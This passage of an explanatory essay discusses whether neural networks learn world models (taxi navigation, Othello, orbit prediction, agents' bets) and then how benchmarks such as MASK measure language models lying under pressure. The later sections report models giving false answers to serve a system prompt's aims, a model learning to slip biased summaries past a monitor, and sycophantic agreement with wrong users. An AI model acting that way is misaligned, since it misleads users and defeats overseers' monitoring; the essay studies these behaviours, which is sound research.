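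The defence does not cover the other two models either. Beckmann and colleagues could recognise only 13 per cent of intersections that reliably in the shortest-route model and 17 per cent in the traffic model. Vafa and colleagues had identified the taxi's position in more than 90 per cent of cases for both, but they used a different method and counted moments on a route instead of intersections, so busy places could have raised their figures. All three models do have an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. When they removed it from the random-walk model, the taxi kept to real streets but rarely reached distant destinations.

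Other changes also improve the directions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers with more layers do substantially better on the taxi task. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a narrow 48-layer transformer succeeded on 78 per cent of rides with forced detours, although it is far smaller than the original random-walk model and its map is about as good as that model's. When such a transformer also learned to predict its own next internal state, the share of streets that Beckmann and colleagues could recover from it rose from 82 to 95 per cent.

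### Boards inside Othello models

Similar evidence had already come from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not just on the previous move. Even so, the transformer nearly always chose legal moves.

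Li's group could read the position of the discs from the network's activity. When they altered that activity to change a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches a game in progress. Anyone who found them would conclude that whoever was calling out the moves had been keeping track of the board.

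Later researchers have added to this evidence. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a process in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves.

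But not every Othello model passes the tests for a coherent map. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested two of the models from Li's group. The model trained on random games scored 98 per cent on compression, and nearly all its games stayed legal however often they replaced its moves. The model trained on championship games scored 0 on compression, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced. Both models had done equally well on the older checks. Expert games presumably cover only a small part of the possible lines of play, much as shortest routes leave out most of the ways to cross a city.

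In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) doubt that such models rely on the whole board. They retrained some Othello models to output the board. The boards contained mistakes, but the legal moves were often still correct. They suggest that a model often recovers just "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves. They also found that models facing a new task tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, somewhat as the salt-seeking animal does with sites that have the same payoff.

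However, a model can have similar patterns for intersections with the same exits and still represent where it is. The random-walk taxi model has such patterns, yet Beckmann and colleagues could tell nearly all of the intersections apart. They argue that the similarity makes the model more reliable. If it mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits, its next direction will still be legal, and it can often use its record of recent positions to recover before it goes wrong.

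### Planets without gravity

In the 2025 work, Vafa and colleagues also simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting their suns and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. For solar systems outside its training data, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet. If their masses are m₁ and m₂ and the distance between them is r, the force is

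F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether their transformer had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They retrained it to predict the force on a planet and then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. A model that had relied on Newton's law all along should have learned this task easily. But its predictions were poor, and the best formula was different for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample it was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they ran the same search on a program that had the true state of each system, they recovered Newton's law.

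Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 slices and given each slice its own label, so the transformer had to learn which slices were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust. The internal activity of transformers that could use the last 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, while that of transformers limited to the last two encoded the force almost perfectly instead.

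The physics makes this unsurprising. Suppose a planet was at r₀ one time step ago and is at r₁ now. Without gravity, it would next be at 2r₁ − r₀, the same distance further along a straight line. Gravity pulls it away from that point, so a transformer given only these two positions has to compute the pull to predict the next one well. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

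The transformers that fitted ellipses made better predictions because noise affected them less, even though their account of gravity was less complete. Liu and colleagues suspect that they would do badly in situations unlike their training, which might include a second star passing close to the planet. Still, the shape of an orbit is also a fact about the world. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use "world model" for many different things, and that any model need only capture what matters for its purpose. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data and different networks, so they haven't shown that the transformer from 2025 also fitted ellipses.

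### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) offers two terms for the difference between these models. *Instrumental knowledge* is knowledge that a system has because it can perform certain tasks. A system has *worldly knowledge* of a fact only if it grasps the fact using a world model that preserves the structure of the real thing. For example, a person knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because she can work out how the two would move.

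Yildirim and Paul asked OpenAI's GPT-4 about the ball and the box ten times, and it was right every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. They suggest that it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works less well for rarer phrases. The example is three years old, and if a newer model answered both versions correctly, it might or might not have a world model.

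Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in 2024 with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined who sat where. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, GPT-4 usually accepted at least one further clue after one set and rejected that same clue after the other.

Yildirim and Paul think instrumental knowledge can contain varying amounts of worldly knowledge. They suggest that the amount depends on a trade-off, because detailed world models take a lot of computation and most tasks don't need them. For example, a rough simulation is enough to tell whether a liquid will run left or right. Training may therefore produce a detailed world model only where common tasks require it.

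They accept the Othello result as evidence that a system can acquire a world model by predicting the next item in a list, but they hesitate to extend it to ordinary language. The Othello model was trained on more than a million games, played on a board with only 64 squares, each with its own label. Nobody knows whether even the largest collections of text cover the physical world as densely.

The taxi models fit the suggested trade-off quite well. A model that only has to produce efficient routes can apparently do so with a compass and a poor map. A random walk can go anywhere, so a model that predicts one has to learn the exits of every intersection, and its map is least reliable in situations that were rare in training. The random-walk model also had the most data, which may explain some of the difference in map quality. Network size can't explain it, because the traffic model is just as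 large and has a poor map.

### Knowing the way and knowing the streets

Yildirim and Paul don't claim that instrumental knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense, which they say must include some worldly content. The shortest-route model is a good test of whether instrumental knowledge should be called knowledge at all, because the model performs so well with so little of a map. It is also a harder case than the language models they had in mind, which can do many different tasks.

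In the model's favour, it doesn't succeed by luck, as Edmund did on the ice. The streets of Manhattan determined the routes it learned from, and if the streets had been different, it would have learned to give different directions. It also seems to have the sort of ability that Hetherington identifies with knowledge, since it can state the shortest route between thousands of pairs of places.

But Hetherington also requires that most of the possible actions that would express the knowledge be true. For example, the knowledge might be that a street leads east from a certain corner. The model will use the street correctly on a shortest route, but if a detour brings the taxi to the same corner, the model may well send it down a street that doesn't exist.

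It therefore seems fair to say that the shortest-route model knows the way between a great many places without knowing the streets, just as a visitor may know the way from her hotel to the station without knowing the town. Nobody thinks "know" is an exaggeration in her case, even though she would be lost after one wrong turn. So instrumental knowledge can properly be called knowledge, as long as whoever ascribes it says which task it is for.

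A critic could object that the visitor would at least notice she was lost, whereas the model goes on giving directions. Ryle would take this seriously, because he thought an intelligent agent must be ready to catch its own lapses. By that standard the random-walk model does better, since it often recovers after getting its position wrong. It is also the better candidate for worldly knowledge of Manhattan, despite the absurd map its directions implied. On an ordinary day, though, a passenger would do better with the shortest-route model, because the random-walk model's routes wander like those it was trained on and often pass the destination before turning back.

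## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Beckmann and colleagues found the random-walk taxi model's map by looking inside the network. An observer may also be able to recover a map from the outside, if the agent can pursue enough different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper also gives a procedure for recovering this model from the agent's choices.

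Their result bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by responding to what they perceive, without internal representations. The fielder who follows his gaze to the ball fits this view well, but he has only one goal, and the theorem is about agents that do well at many.

### A robot at a sticking door

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office where the kitchen door sticks. When it drives forward at the door, it gets into the kitchen with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. Richens and colleagues write such a probability as P_ss'(a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. They define a world model as an approximate list of these probabilities for the whole environment, which anyone could use to simulate it.

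They assume that the environment is a *fully observed Markov process*, meaning that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. They also assume that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Here the policy takes a goal as input, so the robot may act differently in the same place when given a different goal. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. An observer can put several of these in order, as in "go to the kitchen, then to the charger", and can join sequences with "or", as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest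 sequence, so the kitchen example has a depth of 2.

The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Its *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible agent, and Richens and colleagues limit this with a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible robot would achieve some goal 80 per cent of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. This condition concerns only appropriateness but, by the theorem, it implies a kind of accuracy.

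### Finding where the choice switches

To find out what the robot has learned about the door, the observer offers it pairs of bets on how often it will get through in m attempts.

1. The observer starts with k = 0 and gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can drive forward straight away, then try the door m times and get through *at most k* times. Or it can beep straight away, then try the door m times and get through *more than k* times.
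2. He notes the robot's first action, which shows which bet it has taken. He can stop there, because he doesn't need to see it try the door.
3. He puts the robot back where it started, raises k by one and offers it the new pair of bets.
4. He records the first k at which the robot bets on "at most k". If this is k*, he estimates the probability as k*/m.
5. He does the same for every other combination of state, action and outcome.

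The robot has no deadline and can always get back to the door, so its chance of winning either bet depends only on how often the door opens. The table shows these chances for ten attempts. The last column lists the bets a robot with a δ of 0.5 may take, which are those with at least half the better bet's chance of success.

| k | At most k | More than k | Best possible robot bets on | Robot with δ = 0.5 bets on |
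|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | More than k | More than k |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k | Either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k | Either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k | At most k |

The best possible robot switches at k = 3, so the observer's estimate is 3/10. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because the robot would have switched at the same point for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 attempts, it would switch at k = 30, which happens only if the true probability is between about 0.296 and 0.306. With ten attempts, the less competent robot may switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the observer might estimate 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

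### How accurate the recovered model is

If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, driving forward at the door and ending up on the right side of it. The first action adds one more, so a bet with m attempts has depth n = 2m + 1. For ten attempts at the kitchen door, the error is at most 0.14 if the robot is perfect and 0.20 if its δ is 0.5.

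Greater depth can make up for lower competence, because the error bound depends on the two only through (n − 1)(1 − δ). A robot that succeeds a tenth as often as an optimal robot on goals of depth 201 has the same error bound as an optimal robot on goals of depth 21. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose the robot spills a drink on one trip in a thousand. Even if it is perfect at depth 201, the bound allows an error of about 0.003, three times the probability of a spill. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent need not learn such unlikely transitions. This is a serious gap if one of them would do a lot of harm.

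They tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent bets on runs, such as ten failures in a row against three successes in a row. The environment was randomly generated, with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.032 with goals of depth 100, and deeper goals hardly reduced it further. For the agents with the least training, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, even with goals of depth 600.

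The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps give an agent about 100 tries at each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average, so the procedure seems to have recovered nearly everything the best-trained agents had learned. It worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which gave each agent a δ of 1 and made the theorem's guarantee empty. The procedure apparently needs only low regret on average.

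However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's choices alone when he knows the model is there. It doesn't show that an agent built without a world model would develop one, and they rely on the theorem for that claim.

### Why one goal is not enough

A robot that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to know how often the door opens. If its goal is to be in the kitchen at the next step, it will drive forward as long as no other action is more likely to get it there. It would make the same choice if the door opened nine times in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that even when a robot is perfect at every one-step goal, its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability.

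The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so any choice is as good as any other, whatever the probabilities are. A robot's choices there would be arbitrary, but the argument also works for a robot that has reasons to prefer some actions. If each action is better than the others by a tiny amount wherever the robot prefers it, the robot's choices are the only correct ones, and the probabilities can still be almost anything. The observer then learns which action is more likely to achieve a goal, which is a fact about the world but far less than a world model.

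Some goals with no time limit are just as uninformative. If the robot only has to reach the kitchen eventually, it can keep driving at the door until it gets in, however often the door sticks. The shortest-route taxi model likewise had one destination at a time, so it could reach nearly all of them with an incoherent map. A bet on a single attempt, with a depth of 3, would show only whether the robot treats the door as more likely to open than not. The observer learns more from deeper bets because the robot has to compare more finely graded chances. Flexible goals favour accurate perception in animals in a similar way.

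An agent's behaviour in pursuit of one goal can still carry some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves a theorem about agents that collect as much reward as possible, assuming that all environments are equally likely beforehand. With m actions, such an agent's policy carries log₂ m bits about the environment for each state, or about 46 bits in total for 20 states and 5 actions. An observer can learn from the policy which action is best in each state, but this is not enough to determine the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities.

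### Changing worlds, hidden states and random choices

In 2024, Richens and Everitt had proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment, rather than in its goals, must have learned a *causal* model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the office fridge has a light that comes on when the door is open. A robot can predict that an open door and a lit bulb go together without knowing which causes the other, and this may be enough for every goal someone gives it. But if someone takes out the bulb, the robot needs to know that the door will still open.

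*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see everything. For random choices, it requires a δ below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between each pair of bets would succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot without its choices depending on the door. Below that limit, the observer can look for the point at which the robot starts to favour "at most k". The guarantee is weaker, with an error bound of about 0.08 for 100 attempts at the kitchen door and a δ of 0.2, compared with 0.05 for a robot that doesn't choose at random.

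His result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the robot never knows where it is. The robot doesn't need to find its way, because it has no deadline and can wander at random until it has tried the door as often as it needs to. It only has to decide which bet to take, and for that it must have the right probability.

Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. He adds that the result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looks the same can be perfect at those goals without knowing how its world works. A deadline might also undermine the result. The theorem also doesn't explain how a robot that can't tell the kitchen from the corridor could have learned how often the door opens, though presumably someone would have had to tell it.

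Cifuentes also shows that a world model can be recovered from less general agents. When the original procedure offers bets on ten attempts, the robot's goal covers all 1,024 ways those attempts could turn out. Cifuentes needs only goals with two possible sequences, such as three successes in a row or ten failures in a row. For a robot that doesn't choose at random and has a δ below 0.5, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log m)/m, where m is roughly the length of the runs.

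### Does the robot know how often the door opens?

Richens and colleagues say that the theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a world model, and they disclaim any deeper conclusion about what the agent knows or whether it plans with the model. The conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), has a bolder title, since an agent can contain a world model without needing it.

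One reason for doubt is that the observer designs the bets, finds the switch and works out the probability of 0.3, while the robot only beeps or drives forward. The theorem also applies to a robot that just looks up each goal in an enormous table. For the bets on ten attempts, the table would list beeping when k is below 3 and driving forward otherwise, and the number 0.3 need not appear anywhere. Extracting the probability from the table might seem like recovering the shape of a race track from recordings that a go-kart never uses.

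The observer works out the probability from choices the robot itself makes. People do the same with one another's bets. If a gambler accepts some odds on a horse and refuses others, a friend can work out roughly how likely she thinks the horse is to win. The estimate describes the gambler's opinion, even though the friend did the arithmetic and she may never have put a number on it.

The observer also follows the same procedure for every agent and environment, and his only input is the policy. If he gets 0.3 from one robot and 0.8 from another, the difference must come from the robots. Richens and colleagues contrast this with *probes*, small models that researchers train to read facts from a network's internal activity. When a probe succeeds, part of the world model may be in the probe. But a probe might find knowledge that an agent plans too badly to act on, which the observer's procedure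 could miss.

The probability comes from the robot's choices, but the observer assumes that the robot is competent. A robot that wrongly expected the door to open six times in ten would switch at k = 6, and the procedure would return 0.6. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent does well only by the standards of its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. The switch therefore reveals something like a belief, but the observer can conclude that the belief is accurate only if the robot succeeds.

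The observer is still better placed than the murderer at the door, who had to guess what the householder wanted. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers infer an agent's goal from its policy and a model of the world. Here the observer sets the goal and infers the model, though he must assume that the robot pursues the goal he gives it.

A true belief may still fall short of knowledge, as Edmund's did on the ice. Richens and colleagues prove only that a competent agent's choices match the world. They also say the agent must have *learned* its model, but the proof doesn't show this. A designer could have written the table, or it could have arisen by chance. Chance might explain one correct probability, but it isn't a serious explanation for 2,000.

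A better test would be to oil the hinges and let the robot try the door for a while. If it acts in light of how often the door opens, it should change its bets, and perhaps its route to the kitchen. A robot with a fixed table would keep making the same choices. The theorem can't be used to distinguish these robots, because it assumes that the probabilities never change.

Size is another reason to doubt that a very general agent could rely on a table. A table for the bets on 100 attempts in an environment with 2,000 transitions would need about 200,000 entries, which any computer could store. But as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that did well at most of them would have to work out its choices from something much smaller than a table, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. It therefore seems reasonable to credit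 such an agent with what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge. Instrumental knowledge is the safer description for an agent that has shown only that it can make the bets.

### Agents in use

Real environments rarely meet the theorem's assumptions. People oil hinges and move furniture, so the probabilities change. A web agent that has sent an email can't return to the state in which nobody had received it. Zhu describes general agents as facing many partly observed environments and having to work out from experience which kind they are in. A robot new to an office can't yet know how often the door sticks. Its first mistakes would count as incompetence under the theorem, though it may be a good robot because it learns about doors quickly.

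The assumption about competence is just as demanding. Richens and colleagues say that an observer can recover an arbitrarily accurate model from an agent with any δ below 1, if the goals are deep enough. This requires δ to stay the same as the goals get deeper. Suppose instead that a robot succeeds 95 per cent as often as the best possible robot on each sub-goal, and that these ratios multiply. At depth 20, it succeeds 36 per cent as often as the best possible robot, and the error for the kitchen door is guaranteed to be at most 0.25. At depth 100, it succeeds 0.6 per cent as often, and the bound rises to 0.85.

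In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind for imperfect agents that don't choose at random and look only at the present state. For any δ below 1, such an agent will miss the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. They conclude that an observer should test an agent's knowledge of particular transitions without expecting it to be good at everything. A web agent may depend on one or two steps, such as logging in or submitting a form, and have a completely wrong model of pages it never needs.

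Their method uses bets on exactly r successes against exactly r + 1. With ten trials of the kitchen door, the best possible robot switches its bet at r = 3, and the estimate is 3.5/11, or about 0.32. If δ is 0.1 for these goals, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.08, however badly the robot does on other goals.

But to certify that an agent understands a transition, the observer has to supply the transition's true probability, so that he can check whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. If he doesn't know that probability, he can infer from the agent's choices only what probability it seems to expect.

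## Language models that answer wrongly under pressure

An observer has to infer from a robot's bets how often it expects the kitchen door to open. He can ask a language model what it thinks, but its answer may depend on the other text it has been given. Suppose he asks a model whether more than 5 per cent of Americans were living in poverty in 2020, and it correctly says yes. A politician's office then sets up the same model as a press assistant, with instructions to persuade journalists that poverty has almost disappeared. When a journalist asks the assistant the same question, it says no.

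The model is the same in both conversations. It computes each answer from all the text it has received, including the instructions. Its developers have trained it both to get facts right and to do what people ask. A true answer usually does both, because most people who ask a question want the truth. When the two conflict, the model may give a false answer to a question it would otherwise answer truthfully. Like the householder's "no" to the murderer, the press assistant's "no" is inaccurate but serves someone's aims.

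### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A test that only counts correct answers can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the poverty rate from one that knows it and denies it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore compared what models said under pressure with what the same models said when asked neutrally. Their benchmark, or standard set of test questions, has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as the poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. The procedure has four steps:

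1. The researchers give the model a *pressure prompt*, a realistic situation that makes a false answer useful, usually without asking for one outright.
2. In separate conversations, they ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
3. A second language model reads each response and records which answer it commits to, if any.
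4. They compare the answer under pressure with the neutral answer to measure honesty, and the neutral answer with the truth to measure accuracy.

Some examples omit the second step because the pressure prompt already contains the fact. The table shows how the comparison works for the poverty question.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
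| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Yes |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the model says something true that contradicts its own belief, as Kant's householder does if his friend has slipped out of the house. If the model avoids the question under pressure or has no consistent belief, Ren and colleagues count it as neither honest nor lying.

They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that someone will accept it as true. The procedure checks only whether the statement differs from the belief. They rely on the scenarios for the intention, having chosen ones in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody. They define a model's belief as an answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressuring it, and leave open whether models believe things as people do.

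The table gives results for five of the models they tested. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out cases where a model was evasive or had no belief.

| Model | Accurate | Honest | Lied | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 56% |
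| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 49% |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were about equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (a correlation of −0.60).

The second correlation is partly a result of the scoring. A model's honesty score is the percentage of examples on which it did not lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 87 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73, partly because the small model seldom has a consistent belief to contradict. When it does have one and commits to an answer, it lies about half the time. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation with honesty was weaker when they left out examples on which a model had no belief.

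A single response is also poor evidence of how a model will behave. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0 per cent of the examples, compared with 44.5 per cent in a single run. Both calculations used the same neutral answers, so the difference comes from how often its answers under pressure contradicted them.

To see whether GPT-4o would admit to lying, the researchers followed its answers with a question that took it out of its role and removed the pressure. This resembles offering the poker player a prize for naming her card. GPT-4o's replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of cases. The verdicts contain errors, though, and matched the researchers' hand labels for 86.4 per cent of a sample of 150 examples.

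### Newer models and a new way of scoring

Newer models often score much better. The best honesty scores on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK* are about 96. The leaderboard uses 500 examples that developers can't see. Claude Sonnet 4 gets 95.3 when it reasons at length before answering, whereas an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 55.9. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4 in 2026, the same as Anthropic's best earlier models.

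These scores also credit models for evading the question or lacking a belief, which Scale Labs reports happens in roughly 25 to 35 per cent of cases. A model with a score of 96 could therefore have been openly honest in only 61 to 71 per cent of cases. A post introducing *The MASK Benchmark* on the online forum LessWrong adds that the benchmark counts lies of omission as evasion, although they can also mislead people.

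Results for models from Elon Musk's xAI show how much reported lying rates can depend on scoring. The Decoder reports that Grok 4 lied on 43 per cent of the MASK examples, and that Grok 4.1 lied on 49 per cent with thinking mode on and 46 per cent with it off. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives equivalent figures of 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6.

Some of this improvement may be real. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training in which a language model rates how serious any harmful behaviour is and reduces the reward accordingly. But xAI has also changed the test so that a false answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and not stating a belief. xAI doesn't give results under both rules, so readers can't tell how much of the fall is due to better behaviour.

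Models trained with more computing power have tended to lie more, but this pattern may also be changing. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results from seven newer models. Most still fit the pattern, but two are far more honest than it predicts and are among the most accurate.

MASK also does not measure whether a model sounds more confident than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If the model gives the same answer with and without pressure, MASK counts it as honest. Someone who last saw a clock an hour ago and tells a stranger that it is 3:28 misleads the stranger in a similar way, even if that is her best guess.

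### Lie, error or role-play

Whether xAI was right to excuse role-play depends on why the press assistant denies that more than 5 per cent of Americans were poor. It may be lying to the journalist, or it may be playing a press officer as an actor plays Hamlet, without deceiving anybody. Or the instructions may have changed what it believes.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers often can't tell which of these has happened. The paper is about *deception detectors*, methods that could reveal when an AI system is deceiving people, for example from its internal activity. Testing a detector requires responses known to be honest or deceptive. To label a response, a researcher needs to know both what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, just as the murderer at the door needed to know both things about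 the householder. Smith and colleagues think the evidence might not settle these questions for current models.

Smith and colleagues are concerned with *strategic deception*, in which an agent systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring something about. Much misleading behaviour doesn't meet this definition. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it whines just as before, it has probably learned a habit. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would act differently if she had different beliefs about her opponent.

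The same question arises about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues point out that it could have planned this to hide something or simply acquired a reflex. They think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could confirm this.

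Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model intends to deceive, because researchers often use fictional scenarios to get models to deceive at all. A model that plays a dishonest trader may not intend to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues mention an example from MASK in which this is unclear. But the journalist who believes the press assistant is misled either way. So xAI's rule may give a fairer estimate of how often Grok intends to deceive, but a worse estimate of how often people could be misled.

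The third difficulty is that MASK's measure of belief relies on an assumption by Ren and colleagues that a model under pressure still has the belief it revealed under neutral questioning. They removed prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, since these might change the model's belief. But Smith and colleagues found that prompts can sometimes appear to change what a model actually believes. If the press office's instructions included an invented report with a poverty rate of 3 per cent, the model might believe the report, and its "no" would then be honest even though it contradicted its neutral answer.

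Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. This avoids the question of goals but still requires them to identify beliefs.
- They could read the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working out an answer. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models but may not remain a complete solution.
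- They could deliberately train models to deceive, as biologists breed animals for study. The researchers would know what they had trained for, but would still have to establish what the resulting model believes and wants.
- They could collect cases of deception from ordinary use instead of inventing scenarios.
- They could train a detector on simple cases and hope it also works on complicated ones. This has often succeeded in machine learning, but checking it would require the complicated examples that researchers lack.

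They think these methods are valuable but insufficient on their own. They also recommend changing a model's instructions a little at a time to see how its behaviour changes. For example, one could tell the press assistant that the journalist already has the official figures. If it then gives the right answer, it was probably taking account of what the journalist would believe. If it still says "no", it might be following a habit, or it might think that a press officer would give the false answer anyway.

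Ren and colleagues offer separate evidence about models' goals. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and calculated how strongly each model preferred the honest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less on MASK, which suggests that the lies aren't just random mistakes. But a model's stated preferences are also responses to questions, so inferring its goals from them requires assumptions too.

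### Giving way to the user

The pressure can come from the user's opinion. *Sycophancy* is agreement with the user at the expense of truth. xAI tests for it by giving the model a question together with misleading information from the user, and measuring how often the model abandons a correct answer. The rate was 0.01 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 0.04 per cent for Grok 4.6. Gizmodo reports much higher sycophancy scores for Grok 4.1, 0.19 in its thinking mode and 0.23 otherwise, though xAI may have calculated these differently. Anthropic also reports a marked improvement for Claude Sonnet 5, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses.

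A very low rate could mislead, because the user in xAI's test is always wrong. A model that ignored every user would get a perfect score, just as a deaf impala that always ran would never fail to run from a lion. People need a model that gives way to good objections and resists bad ones, which depends on sensitivity as well as the response threshold.

Suppose a model accepts 60 per cent of correct objections and 20 per cent of mistaken ones, which makes its d′ about 1.1. Its developers then train it to accept only 2 per cent of mistaken objections. If the training has only raised its threshold for accepting objections, the model will now accept just 17 per cent of correct ones. It will look much less sycophantic but be no better at telling who is right. To find out whether this has happened, the developers would also have to test it with users who are correct.

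Suppose a user insists that the capital of France is Lyon, and the model apologises and agrees. Millar thinks knowledge tends to make a belief secure, so giving up the belief at the first challenge would suggest that the model never knew the answer. But the model may still believe the capital is Paris and be saying what the user wants to hear, or it may have taken the user's confidence as evidence and changed its mind.

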